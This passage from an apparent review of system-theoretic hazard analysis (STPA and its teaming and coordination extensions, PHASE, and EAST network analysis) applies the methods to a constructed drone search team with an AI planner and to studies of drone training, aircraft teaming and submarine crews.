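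In the remaining scenario, the software updates its plan so often that the operator cannot finish assessing one version before the next arrives, and so never stops reviewing. Suppose a proper review takes 40 seconds and a new plan arrives every 30 seconds. No operator, however skilled, could complete a review in time. Nothing has failed, and each new plan may be better than the last, but the operator must either approve a plan without reading it fully or let the aircraft wait.

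Johnson and colleagues respond by requiring that constant updates never prevent the operator from giving input. They do not specify how to achieve this. A designer could freeze the plan during a review, but then the operator might approve a plan that is already out of date. Replacing a plan only when the new one is much better would reduce interruptions, but it might suppress a small change that matters. For this reason, they say analysts must apply STPA again after every design change.

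The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. These counts don't measure how likely or serious the scenarios are. The model was abstract and no operators took part. Johnson and colleagues argue that simulation reveals only what the experimenters choose to test, which is a fair reason to do the analysis first. But measuring how long a review lasts and how often plans change requires a simulation or a real crew.

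Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of hazards that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In her 2026 paper, Leveson is more cautious about HAZOP, a method in which a team works through a design looking for deviations such as "no flow". She writes that there have been very few scientific comparisons with STPA and that the published ones have weaknesses. The best, in her view, is a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues. The HAZOP team had produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that had less than half the people and time, and did not know about the fire, identified the causes. The result is encouraging, but the study used a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something, so on that incident STPA could only do as well or better.

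### When the controller is a learned model

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how well STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems. One uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, another learns by trial and error to set insulin doses, and the third generates images for film storyboards. They used this work to develop PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guide for people without training in safety engineering. They conclude that the steps of STPA need few changes for AI.

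The process model changes most. In conventional software, an analyst can often find the variable that records whether an aircraft has landed and work out what sets it. A learned model may have no such variable. Rismani and colleagues observe that developers choose the training data and the architecture but do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what the model learns. PHASE records changes in these learned internal patterns as changes in the controller's process model. This lets the analyst document the problem but not inspect the patterns themselves. If P in the constructed team is a learned model, a scenario can state that P mistakes a snow-covered tent for a rock, but only testing can show whether and how often it does.

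P's competence also depends on its input. It may find people reliably on open ground and miss them under trees, so the context of an unsafe control action has to include the input, such as "P does not propose a second pass over the wood when the patrol is there and fog hides the ground." With an ordinary program, an analyst can compare the code with its specification to find inputs it will handle badly. Nobody has written down the rule by which a learned P gets from an image to a task, so the analyst can't make that comparison. The analyst can instead list the conditions in which someone has tested P and treat its behaviour in all others as unknown. M needs that list too, because M's process model has to include what P is bad at.

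Training and updating then become controlled processes themselves. Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, several of which show teams controlling datasets and models long before anyone uses the product. In the sepsis project, for example, the data team could choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on those variables might score well in tests but be useless on the ward, where it is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis. They also found that model developers often work with data that another group collected earlier, with no feedback between the two groups.

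For the constructed team, the analyst would add P's supplier as a controller with the action "release an update". One unsafe control action is releasing an update that nobody has tested on the terrain the team is about to search. Meeting the matching constraint requires feedback from missions, including images in which P missed someone, and an armed force may be unwilling to give those to a company. An update can also immediately make M's knowledge of P out of date, even if it improves P on average.

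The evidence for PHASE is modest. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the results against published work and with experts, and four graduate students tried an early draft of the guide. None of the three systems was military or an AI agent that pursues goals over many steps. Rismani and colleagues also point out that a diagram of commands and feedback captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. Their conclusion that STPA needs few changes is convincing for drawing the control structure and finding the responsible people, but less convincing for explaining why a learned controller acts as it does, because the fourth step depends on a process model that the analyst cannot inspect.

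### Commanders, suppliers and regulators

The same loop also describes management. Leveson attaches responsibility to the controller, authority to its control actions and accountability, at least in part, to feedback. Writing down all three exposes mismatches between them. In the constructed team, C is responsible for keeping the drones out of the helicopter's airspace. After M's link fails, C can announce new limits but nobody can enter them into P, so C is still responsible but no longer has full authority.

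Harrington's (2025) master's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, supervised by Leveson, extends the method to these upper levels, using the system that oversees home medical tests in the United States as its case. The control structure runs from the federal government through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to manufacturers, sellers, clinicians and patients. Nobody designed this system as a whole. As medical devices came to include software, for example, the FDA's responsibilities began to overlap with those of an agency for health information technology, and gaps opened elsewhere.

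Regulators' decisions fit the same four types. The FDA could approve a test that people cannot use safely, or approve one too late to provide data in a health emergency. It could also change its rules so often that nobody can tell how they affect safety. Johnson's operator has a similar problem, but the FDA's would develop over years.

Harrington contributes mainly to the fourth step, where engineers often lack training in human factors. She uses Thomas's scheme, which divides scenarios into four classes, and adds 113 prompts drawn from research on memory, attention, workload, trust and similar topics. The classes can be applied to the headquarters that wrote P's takeover rule in the constructed example. The unsafe control action is that headquarters does not suspend the rule when P has been sending drones into helicopter airspace.

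- *The feedback is right, but the controller acts unsafely.* Incident reports describe the problem accurately, and headquarters does nothing because it assumes the supplier is dealing with it.
- *The feedback is wrong or missing.* Crews do not report near misses because they expect to be blamed for them.
- *The controller acts safely, but the action does not arrive.* Headquarters suspends the rule and the order never reaches this unit.
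- *The action arrives, but the process behaves as if it had not.* The unit receives the order, and P goes on taking over because nobody there knows how to change the setting.

A better incident form would help with only the second of these four. The supplier and the regulator each need their own entries, because either could get something wrong even if headquarters got all of this right. A military regulator might approve P for use based on tests in which M's link always worked. A purchasing office might sign a contract that doesn't require the supplier to report faults that other customers discover.

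Feedback at these levels is often limited. In her 2026 paper, Leveson describes the oversight of a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, that exploded in 2014. Inspectors confirmed each year that the company had the right written procedures but, partly for lack of resources, made only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. A regulator that sees only documents will base its process model on written procedures, which may differ from what people do. For the drone team, a regulator would need to know how often P takes over, what M rejects, and how often V has to recall a drone.

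Harrington's case is civilian. A military chain of command has more explicit authority than a health system, which should make the upper levels of the diagram easier to draw. It may also make them more misleading, because people have stronger reasons to hide a departure from orders. One of her prompts covers this situation, in which a manager gives an instruction that would be safe if people worked as the documents describe, but they have developed workarounds and do not trust the manager enough to mention them.

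## Finding hazards in shared and changing authority

In ordinary STPA, the analyst tabulates unsafe control actions one controller at a time, which works well when each decision belongs to a single controller. When two controllers can direct the same drone, an order that is safe by itself may be dangerous when combined with the other controller's. In the constructed drone team, M can safely do nothing if P has already ordered a drone out of the helicopter's way. If P is waiting for M to act, the same inaction could end in a collision.

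*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. All four can occur in the constructed example. There is a gap after M's link fails, because nobody can enter new airspace limits into P. V and P have overlapping authority to direct a drone, so V might recall it and P might send it straight back. The transfer of authority can go wrong when the link recovers. Nobody has specified how the takeover ends, so M may resume giving approvals while P goes on issuing tasks. There may also be a mismatch, with M thinking that V is keeping the drones away from the helicopter while V thinks M is doing it.

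A good analyst could find these problems with ordinary STPA. The context of an unsafe control action can include what another controller has done, and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) already includes coordination among controllers in its classification of accident causes. In their study of plan approval, Johnson and colleagues asked the designers which controller must make sure that a plan remains suitable between its approval and execution. However, their model was a single chain from operator to software to aircraft. When several chains lead to the same aircraft, many more such questions arise, and an analyst needs a systematic way to find them.

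An early attempt came from the car industry. The 2014 master's thesis *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* used STPA's results for individual controllers to look for conflicts between them. It reports conflicts among three driver-assistance systems that would have kept the systems from working together successfully. Two later extensions of STPA cover people as well as machines.

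### STPA-Coordination

In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, a 2017 MIT doctoral thesis, Kip Johnson (not Elias Johnson, first author of the plan-approval study) adds steps to STPA for working out how poor coordination can lead to unsafe control. The analyst uses four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements as prompts.

*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) follows the thesis in distinguishing coordination from communication. If a rule reserved certain heights for the helicopter, V and H could coordinate without communicating. V and P could still send the same drone in opposite directions even if they exchanged messages constantly.

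*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the training of Norwegian drone operators. Its nine elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. To find scenarios, an analyst can take an unsafe control action and ask how a flaw in each element might cause it. In the constructed example, suppose V has just ordered a drone out of a sector because the helicopter is coming, and P sends a drone back in. The table gives a plain working definition of each of these five elements and a possible explanation for P's action.

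| Element | Working definition | Why P might send a drone back in |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may decide, and whose order prevails | V can override a task, but P's rules allow it to issue a new one immediately |
| Communication | Passing on information and intentions | V's order goes straight to the drone, and P receives no copy |
| Feedback | Information about the effects of an action | P detects that the drone has left and records only an unfinished search |
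| Predictability | Being able to anticipate what others will do | V does not expect P to reassign the unfinished search, so V looks away |
| Common understanding | Agreement about the situation and what an order means | V means "keep every drone out", but P registers one drone as unavailable and sends another |

Checking each element separately can show that a remedy is weak. Copying P on V's order would fix the communication problem, but P could still send a different drone. V needs a way to close the sector to all drones, and this new control action needs its own analysis.

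Johnson tried the extension on plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside military and civil traffic, and reports that it gave additional insights into hazardous coordination compared with the official hazard analysis. This comparison is useful because the official analysts were not trying to make the new method look good, but Johnson both invented the extension and judged what it had added. The thesis also extends CAST, the accident-investigation method based on STAMP, and applies it to a friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq in 2003.

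### The loyal wingman and later applications

The next application was to air combat. *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019) describes how the US Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to develop an uncrewed aircraft as a fighter pilot's wingman. Such an aircraft could fly in conditions that a crewed fighter could not, and would keep people out of the enemy's range. Robertson used ordinary STPA because earlier safety analyses of autonomous aircraft had concentrated on component reliability.

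Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, applied STPA-Coordination to a similar "loyal wingman" and derived 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Pennington and colleagues report that building the model in SysML, a standard language for describing engineered systems, took 54 hours. That is manageable for an aircraft programme, but they also found that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system, which suggests that the quality of the scenarios still depends on the analyst.

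*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents this line of work in the journal *Safety Science*. Stensrud and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the method is useful for modelling complex interactions between human and AI agents in air combat. That is a more limited claim than saying the method reduces accidents, which would need evidence from aircraft in service.

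Researchers have since used the method on other systems. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) derives 139 design constraints for an autonomous satellite system by examining coordination between levels of the hierarchy (vertical coordination). *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements* (Shea, 2025) follows the procurement of a small drone. That analysis produced 41 design considerations for the preliminary design review and 78 for the later critical design review, which suggests that an early analysis will need extending as a design becomes more detailed.

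These projects show that people other than Johnson can carry out the method. They are weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives, because Johnson supervised the theses by Pennington, Matarazzo and Shea.

### STPA-Teaming: how a team can change

Kopeikin's extension, STPA-Teaming, looks for orders and omissions that are hazardous together. It builds on a description of teams that Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, developed for aviation. They use seven structural dimensions to describe the relationship between controllers:

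- **Types of controller:** both human, both machine, or one of each.
- **Hierarchy:** one supervises the other, they are peers, or the relationship is a mixture.
- **Intent:** cooperative, adversarial or mixed.
- **Connectivity:** global, local or disconnected.
- **Information exchange:** active messages, passive observation, or none, in which case each controller has to predict the other.
- **Roles and responsibilities:** prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc.
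- **Origins:** designed together, or meeting for the first time in the field.

In the constructed example, M starts as P's supervisor, and they exchange messages over a link. When the link fails, they are disconnected, M no longer supervises P, and M has to predict what P will do. An analyst who recorded only the starting structure would miss all three changes. Unlike M and P, H and the drones may be meeting for the first time over the valley, and perhaps nobody designed their procedures to fit together.

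Kopeikin and colleagues also identify nine collaborative dynamics, which are ways that controllers work together or change their relationships. Plain definitions and constructed examples follow.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have process models that agree well enough for the task | M and V have the same helicopter route in mind |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate without one commanding the other | M and V agree which of them will watch a damaged drone |
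| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers each supply part of the control that a process needs | P chooses where a drone searches, and V adjusts its height |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may take the same decision | V and P can both move a drone out of a sector |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a decision to another | P takes over new search tasks from M |
| Dynamic authority | The decisions a controller may take change during the operation | M can no longer reject P's tasks |
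| Dynamic hierarchy | The question of who directs whom gets a new answer | P stops working under M's supervision |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or vehicles join or leave | H arrives halfway through the search |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers form or break | M's link to P fails |

A single link failure accounts for four of these rows: transfer of authority, dynamic authority, dynamic hierarchy and dynamic connectivity. Each row raises a different design question, such as whether M automatically regains the right to reject tasks when the link is restored.

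Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature to see how often designers use such arrangements. The examples included formation flying, drone light shows and ground stations that assist a lone pilot. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The authors caution that the exercise is "not a quantitative analysis representative of all systems". Some of the difference may reflect what people write about, since designers can describe ambitious teamwork long before they make it work.

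The sample does show that designers are planning for shared and changing authority. In 2023, Kopeikin and colleagues said that none of the main team-like aviation concepts they listed, including single-pilot airliners and crewed-uncrewed teams, had entered service. Systems not yet in service have no accident record, so analysts have to first look for hazards in models of them.

### Sixteen combinations of two orders

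Suppose the designers of the constructed drone team give M a backup radio. M can now directly order a drone into or out of a sector, even when the main link to P has failed. P can give the same two orders. The radio lets M keep some control over where the drones search during a link failure, but M and P then share authority over the same drone without being able to talk to each other.

An unsafe combination of control actions is a set of actions or omissions by two or more controllers that are hazardous together. M and P can each give or withhold each of the two orders, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. As in ordinary STPA, whether a combination is hazardous depends on the context. Here, a drone is searching a sector that the helicopter is about to enter. The drone stays there unless someone orders it out, and it obeys the latest order it has received. If ordered "in", it stays,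 or returns if it has left.

| | P gives neither order | P orders it out | P orders it in | P gives both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M gives neither order** | Hazardous | Safe if in time | Hazardous | Depends on timing |
| **M orders it out** | Safe if in time | Safe if in time | Depends on timing | Depends on timing |
| **M orders it in** | Hazardous | Depends on timing | Hazardous | Depends on timing |
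| **M gives both orders** | Depends on timing | Depends on timing | Depends on timing | Depends on timing |

In four combinations, nobody orders the drone out, so it is still there when the helicopter arrives. The top-left combination is easy to overlook because neither controller does anything. M and P may each have a good reason for staying silent, such as expecting the other to act.

In nine combinations, the drone receives orders in both directions, and its position depends on which order arrives last. An analyst using STPA assumes the worst case, so these count as hazardous too. The remaining three combinations clear the sector if the order arrives early enough. They protect the helicopter but interrupt the search, and if nobody sends a drone back afterwards, the team may fail to find the patrol.

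If the drone starts outside the sector instead, silence from both controllers is safe for the helicopter and an order to enter is dangerous. A rule such as "if in doubt, give no order" would therefore protect the helicopter in this case but endanger it when the drone starts inside. To use such a rule safely, M would have to know where the drone is, which M may not know after a link failure.

### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

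For *n* controllers that can each give or withhold the same *k* orders, the number of combinations is:

N = 2ⁿᵏ

Giving V the same two orders as M and P raises the total from 16 to 64. Five controllers with four orders each would have 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, and the analyst would have to repeat the analysis in every context. Kopeikin manages this growth with an abstraction-based algorithm that also automates part of the search.

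Abstraction means leaving out details until they are needed. The constructed example can illustrate the principle, though not Kopeikin's full algorithm. The analyst first ignores who gives each order and asks only whether anyone orders the drone in and whether anyone orders it out. There are then four cases, however many controllers there are:

| Orders the drone receives | Combinations with M and P | Combinations with M, P and V |
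|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| In only | 3 | 7 |
| Out only | 3 | 7 |
| Both in and out | 9 | 49 |
| **Total** | **16** | **64** |

If the drone is inside the sector, "out only" is safe as long as the order comes in time, so the analyst can set that case aside when looking for gaps and conflicts. The other cases may need only a few general requirements. For example, a rule that a closed sector overrides all search tasks would resolve many conflicts, whoever gave the orders.

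Grouping controllers can hide an important difference between them. "Someone orders the drone out" treats M and P alike, although an order over M's backup radio might take much longer to arrive. The analyst then has to split the group and examine the controllers separately. Software can list every combination, but a person still has to know that the radio is slow.

### Eight orderings of two actions

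Two of STPA's four types of unsafe control action concern whether an action is given or withheld. The other two concern timing and duration, so STPA-Teaming also compares when different controllers' actions start and end. For each pair of actions, it checks whether the start or end of one comes before or after the start or end of the other. These four comparisons have two possible results each, which gives eight orderings.

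In the constructed example, M's action is closing a sector and P's action is running a search there. The closure lasts until M reopens the sector, and the search lasts until P ends the task. The table shows what could go wrong as the helicopter crosses.

| Ordering | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Closure starts before search starts | The drone treats the newer search task as replacing the closure |
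| Closure starts before search ends | The drone completes its task before leaving |
| Closure ends before search starts | M reopens the sector too soon, and a drone enters while the helicopter is there |
| Closure ends before search ends | M reopens the sector too soon, and a paused search resumes |
| Search starts before closure starts | The drone is too far inside the sector to leave in time |
| Search starts before closure ends | P does not know about the closure and sends a drone in |
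| Search ends before closure starts | The drone waits inside for its next task, and the closure only stops drones from entering |
| Search ends before closure ends | The helicopter is safe, but the sector stays closed after it leaves and part of the search remains undone |

Each of these eight orderings is a single comparison, not a separate timeline, and any actual sequence in which no two events coincide satisfies four of them. The analyst uses them to ask questions that "too early" or "too late" might not suggest. For instance, a closure can start on time and still fail because the drone gives a later task higher priority.

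Several of the problems need different remedies. A drone that completes its task before leaving needs a rule about priority, and one that is too far inside the sector needs an earlier warning. Neither remedy will help if M reopens the sector too soon, so before reopening it, M needs confirmation that the helicopter has left.

### From a combination to its causes

After finding an unsafe combination, the analyst asks how a competent team could produce it. Kopeikin and colleagues extend STPA's control structure so that each controller models its collaborators, other controllers and the environment, as well as the process it controls. In the constructed example, the analysis therefore includes M's beliefs about what P will do.

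In one combination, neither M nor P orders the drone out. The analyst first considers how the controllers might have reached their decisions. M may expect P to clear the sector, while P may not act because it has no information about the helicopter. The analyst then looks for factors inside each controller. M might be busy with another drone's images, or P's program might give an unfinished search priority over a change of sector.

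Next, the analyst looks for causes in the nine dynamics. M and P may have different helicopter routes in their process models, which is a failure of cognitive alignment. The warning about the helicopter might also reach M just as the main link fails. M assumes the takeover has made P responsible, but P never received the warning. This is a failed transfer of authority, and it could happen even if both follow their instructions.

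The final stage, which is close to ordinary STPA, covers other causes, including faults in the paths that carry orders and feedback. For example, a flat battery in M's backup radio could stop an order from arriving.

The scenarios suggest that the team should always have one controller responsible for clearing the sector, and that M and P must both know which of them it is. They also suggest that only the person who closes a sector should be able to reopen it. But if M closes a sector and then loses both links, nobody can reopen it, even if the patrol is inside. Giving C the authority to reopen the sector would solve that problem but create new combinations to check.

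### What the crewed-uncrewed aircraft case adds

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that had already undergone a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. Kopeikin then used the same case to show how an engineer can trace such results back to decisions about the team's design.

This is evidence that the extra steps can lead an analyst to something new, but not that they always do or that they are worth the extra work. A second analysis of any system may find more than the first because the analyst has more time or understands the system better. Kopeikin also developed the method, and a less experienced user might find fewer causes. To isolate the effect of STPA-Teaming, separate teams with similar skills would have to analyse the same system in the same time, with only some using the extension.

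The number of new causes also matters less than what they are. One missed handover that could cause a collision may be more important than twenty minor delays.

### Confused roles and too many alerts in Norway

Stensrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied STPA-Coordination to a certification course for Valkyrie, a system that lets operators manage several drones together. The five-day course consisted of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days flying real drones.

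Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and monitored the search, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The drones could avoid collisions and carry out some reconnaissance tasks by themselves, and fallback software took over in situations such as a lost link. The constructed drone team is similar, but M and V do not swap roles.

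The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefing records. They focused on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one session, and the trainees completed the other in reduced visibility under low cloud.

Operators were sometimes unsure whether a message from their partner was a command or a suggestion between equals, especially when they were swapping roles. This delayed tasks and left the two operators with different expectations. For example, if a vehicle operator says that a drone's battery is low, the mission operator could take this as information or as an instruction to end the task.

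Alerts such as "new detection" were useful, but with several drones in the air they sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed information or responded late. Stensrud and colleagues recommend filtering and prioritising alerts. The filter would also need analysis, because it could hide the only alert that would reveal a misunderstanding between two operators.

The fallback procedures worked reliably when links failed or batteries ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor information the system would prioritise and whether it would continue a task. Testing only the fallback software would have missed this uncertainty. Stensrud and colleagues propose clearer displays of task status and command authority, and changes to training.

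The study does not establish the researchers' further claims that STPA-Coordination gave a completeness that ad hoc methods could not achieve, and that the resulting measures directly improved the clarity of authority. The researchers did not apply another method to the same sessions, so we cannot tell what ordinary STPA or a careful debriefing would have missed. Coordination problems observed during the course prompted the analysis, so the method may have organised some findings that the instructors already had.

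The claim of improvement is similarly weak, because the paper reports no measurements from before and after the changes. Two sessions on one day also cannot show how common role confusion or alert overload is among trained crews. For a team like the constructed one, the study still suggests examining the moment when operators change roles and the alerts they receive during the change.

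## Mapping tasks, communication and information as networks

EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) begins with what passes between people and machines, whereas STPA begins with who may give orders to whom. The operators on the Norwegian drone course also had trouble with messages, because they could not always tell a command from a suggestion. In EAST, the analyst draws one network of who communicates with whom, another of the tasks and a third of the information in use, and then combines them. The method rests on a disputed theory of what it means for a team to know what is going on.

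### Who needs to know what

Most research on situation awareness uses Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of extending the idea to teams. In Endsley's account, each member needs the knowledge their own role requires, and members share only the knowledge their roles have in common. Eduardo Salas and colleagues put more weight on how members exchange what they know and revise their own understanding of the situation. Both accounts place awareness in people, whereas in distributed situation awareness, which Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006, it belongs to the whole system, including its instruments. Members need compatible rather than identical views of the situation, which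 they maintain by passing information to one another.

In the constructed drone team, H knows about the fog, V knows the battery levels, and M knows which woods the drones have covered. On the distributed account, nobody needs to know all three, provided that H's change of route reaches M before M approves a task that crosses it. Endsley's account leads to much the same conclusion, because M's role requires knowing the helicopter's route. The accounts differ if the new route is on M's map but M has not looked at it. An analyst using the distributed account would count the route as present in the system and investigate why it never got from the screen to M. On Endsley's definition, neither M nor the screen is aware of the route, because M has not seen it and the screen does not understand or predict anything.

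Another tradition emphasises shared mental models, meaning common knowledge about the task and the team. In the constructed team, M and V do need some knowledge in common, since "sector closed" has to mean the same thing to both. Roberts, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, describe an influential model of teamwork based on shared mental models, mutual trust and communication in which people confirm what they heard. They note that few studies have tested how the model's parts affect performance, and that most models of teamwork come from research on all-human teams.

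*Towards Modeling Situational Awareness Through Visual Attention in Clinical Simulations* (2026) offers some evidence for the distributed account of situation awareness. In virtual-reality simulations of cardiac arrest, people giving chest compressions looked at fewer things, and team leaders widened their monitoring. This fits Stanton's claim that one agent can make up for another's loss of awareness. But gaze data show where people looked, not what they understood, and Endsley's account also predicts that people in different roles will attend to different things.

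The choice of theory affects how an analyst would check M's awareness. The analyst could pause a simulation and ask M where the helicopter is, or follow the helicopter's position through the logs. Doing both is better, because M might guess correctly from old information, and the logs might include a delivered message that M never read.

### From a transcript to three networks

Stanton's *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* presents a study of a submarine crew returning to periscope depth. As the submarine rises, the crew cannot see the ships above and has to find them by sound, so missing one could lead to a collision. The data were transcripts of speech between the sound room, where the crew listens for other vessels, and the control room.

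In one exchange, a controller in the sound room reports a faint new contact and its bearing. The operations officer confirms it as a new track, and the controller replies that analysis has begun. In EAST, this exchange adds messages in both directions between two agents, and adds "contact" and "track" to the information used in a task such as detecting nearby ships. Some lines of the transcript have question marks in place of the speaker, so the network probably has gaps too.

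The social network has nine agents and 29 one-way links. The task network has 14 tasks, linked where one leads to or depends on another, and seven of them lead into "detect close contacts". The information network links items that belong together, such as a contact and its course. To combine the networks, the analyst labels each item of information with the agents who use it and the tasks that need it. The analyst can then see which agents perform a task without an item it needs. In the constructed drone team, for example, M would appear beside "approve task" but not beside "helicopter's route", which the task needs.

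Transcribing speech takes a long time, and recording it can disturb the work. Interviews are quicker, but they cannot show how often people communicate. Interviewees may also describe an official channel that nobody uses.

### Density and centrality

Density is the share of possible links that exist. For a network with *n* nodes and *L* two-way links:

density = 2L / (n(n − 1))

If the analyst counts each direction separately, the number of possible links doubles, and density becomes L / (n(n − 1)). The submarine's social network has a density of 29/72, or 0.40.

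The constructed drone team has six nodes (C, M, P, V, H and D). Suppose that the logs of one shift show six two-way links: C–M, C–H, M–V, M–P, P–D and V–D. The control structure also let C give V orders directly, but on this shift C sent everything for V through M. Six nodes could have 15 links, so the density is 6/15, or 0.40. The submarine team has the same density but hardly anything else in common with the drone team, so density reveals little by itself.

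Centrality measures how prominent a node is. Degree centrality divides a node's number of links, *k*, by the number of other nodes:

degree centrality = k / (n − 1)

Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness of i = sum over all pairs (s, t) of [shortest routes from s to t through i] / [all shortest routes from s to t]

The sum excludes pairs containing *i*. If a pair has two shortest routes, a node on only one of them scores a half. The results for the constructed team are below.

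| Node | Links | Degree centrality | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, mission operator | 3 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| C, command post | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| V, vehicle operator | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| P, AI planner | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| D, drones | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| H, helicopter crew | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

C and D have the same number of links, but C's betweenness is eight times as high because everything between the helicopter (H) and the rest of the team goes through C, which leaves H isolated if C is busy.

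EAST studies often use sociometric status, the number of messages an agent sends and receives divided by the number of other agents. In Stanton's submarine figures, the officer of the watch handled 91 messages and the captain 24, giving scores of about 11 and 3. Stanton and Harvey (2017), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, argue that the most connected nodes have the most influence over how the whole system behaves. The submarine figures give reason to doubt this, because a captain who handles few messages can still stop the ascent with one order. A high score is better evidence that someone relays a lot of information and may become a bottleneck.

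### The same density with a different link missing

If the link C–M breaks in the constructed team, density falls from 6/15 to 5/15. The network splits in two, with C and H on one side and everyone else on the other, so the helicopter's position can no longer reach P.

If the M–P link breaks instead, density also falls to 5/15, but the network stays connected because M can still reach P through V and the drones. In theory, the team can survive this failure.

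The analyst still has to check what each link on that path can carry. V can order a drone to hold, change height or return, but these orders cannot include a helicopter's route. P may also respond to a recall by sending another drone, as in the STPA-Coordination example. The path through V and D is useless for this message unless the designers add a way for V to close a sector.

### What a link leaves out

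Even when a link can carry a message, the network does not show whether the message was timely, understood or true. In the constructed team, H might report a new route at 10:00 and C might pass it on at 10:06, after M has approved a task across it. M might also receive the message in time but read the wrong grid square, or an enemy might have sent a false position. The network and its density of 0.40 are the same in all three cases.

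The number of messages between two operators does not measure how well they understand each other. Operators who keep asking each other to repeat themselves will exchange more messages than operators who understand each other immediately. Silence may mean either that nothing has changed or that nobody has noticed a change.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* discusses two naval collisions, one involving the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the other the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad. According to the review, the crews had enough data from radar and other displays but never formed an understanding of the situation that they could act on. The review suggests using EAST to look for slow or missing communication. That might help, but a network that recorded only the link from radar to operator would show that information arrived without showing whether the operator understood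 it.

An AI teammate can also have every link it needs and still pass on too little information, as in the study of volunteered information that the National Academies committee cites. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes a similar pattern in a simulated drone crew, where teams with software in one of the roles performed as well as teams of human novices but volunteered less information. A diagram of who could contact whom would not show this difference, which appears only when the analyst separates volunteered messages from answers to requests.

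An analyst can also record beside each link when the information was produced and received, whether the receiver confirmed it, and what independent check exists. Confirmation helps establish that M understood the message, but not that the message is true, because M can correctly repeat a false position. Whether M should trust the message is a separate question of reliance on its source.

### Breaking links on purpose

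Stanton and Harvey adapted EAST to look for future risks. They assume that most, if not all, accidents happen at least partly because information fails to pass between agents or tasks. In their example, the Zeebrugge ferry left harbour without anyone having told the bridge about the state of the bow doors. The missing message explains the departure well, but not the cost savings that Rasmussen found behind the accident.

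In the broken-links method, the analyst removes one link at a time from the social and task networks. For each item of information that should cross the link, the analyst writes down what could happen without it and how to prevent that. The analyst does not remove links from the information network, on the reasoning that information goes missing only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on.

They tried the method on Royal Navy training in which a Hawk jet imitates a missile skimming the sea. Ships' crews need this practice. In 1982, the crew of HMS Sheffield detected an Exocet missile too late to react, and it hit the ship and killed 20 of them. The later report severely criticised training and procedures. According to Stanton, Harvey and Allison (2019), in *Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP)*, the Hawk has to fly at about 50 feet to imitate such a missile. It has no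 radar altimeter to measure its height accurately, so its pilots judge their height partly from the waves.

The data came from official documents and two interviews with one expert, who also checked the networks. The social network has seven agents and 19 links, the task network has ten tasks and 12 links, and the information network has 25 items and 50 links. One of the agents is the sea, which gives the pilot cues but receives nothing. The pilot has the highest sociometric status, 1.33. The analysis identified 137 risks by breaking the 31 links in the social and task networks one at a time.

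One broken link runs from the pilot to the duty holder, the person accountable for the risk to life. If the duty holder does not hear about near misses, they cannot take them into account. The proposed remedy is to require pilots to report all relevant incidents clearly. But the expert had told the researchers that pilots disagree about what counts as a near miss, and an instruction to report them would not resolve that disagreement. Stanton and Harvey acknowledge that EAST deals with the consequences of an action more than its causes, so before choosing a remedy, an analyst would have to ask why a message might not arrive.

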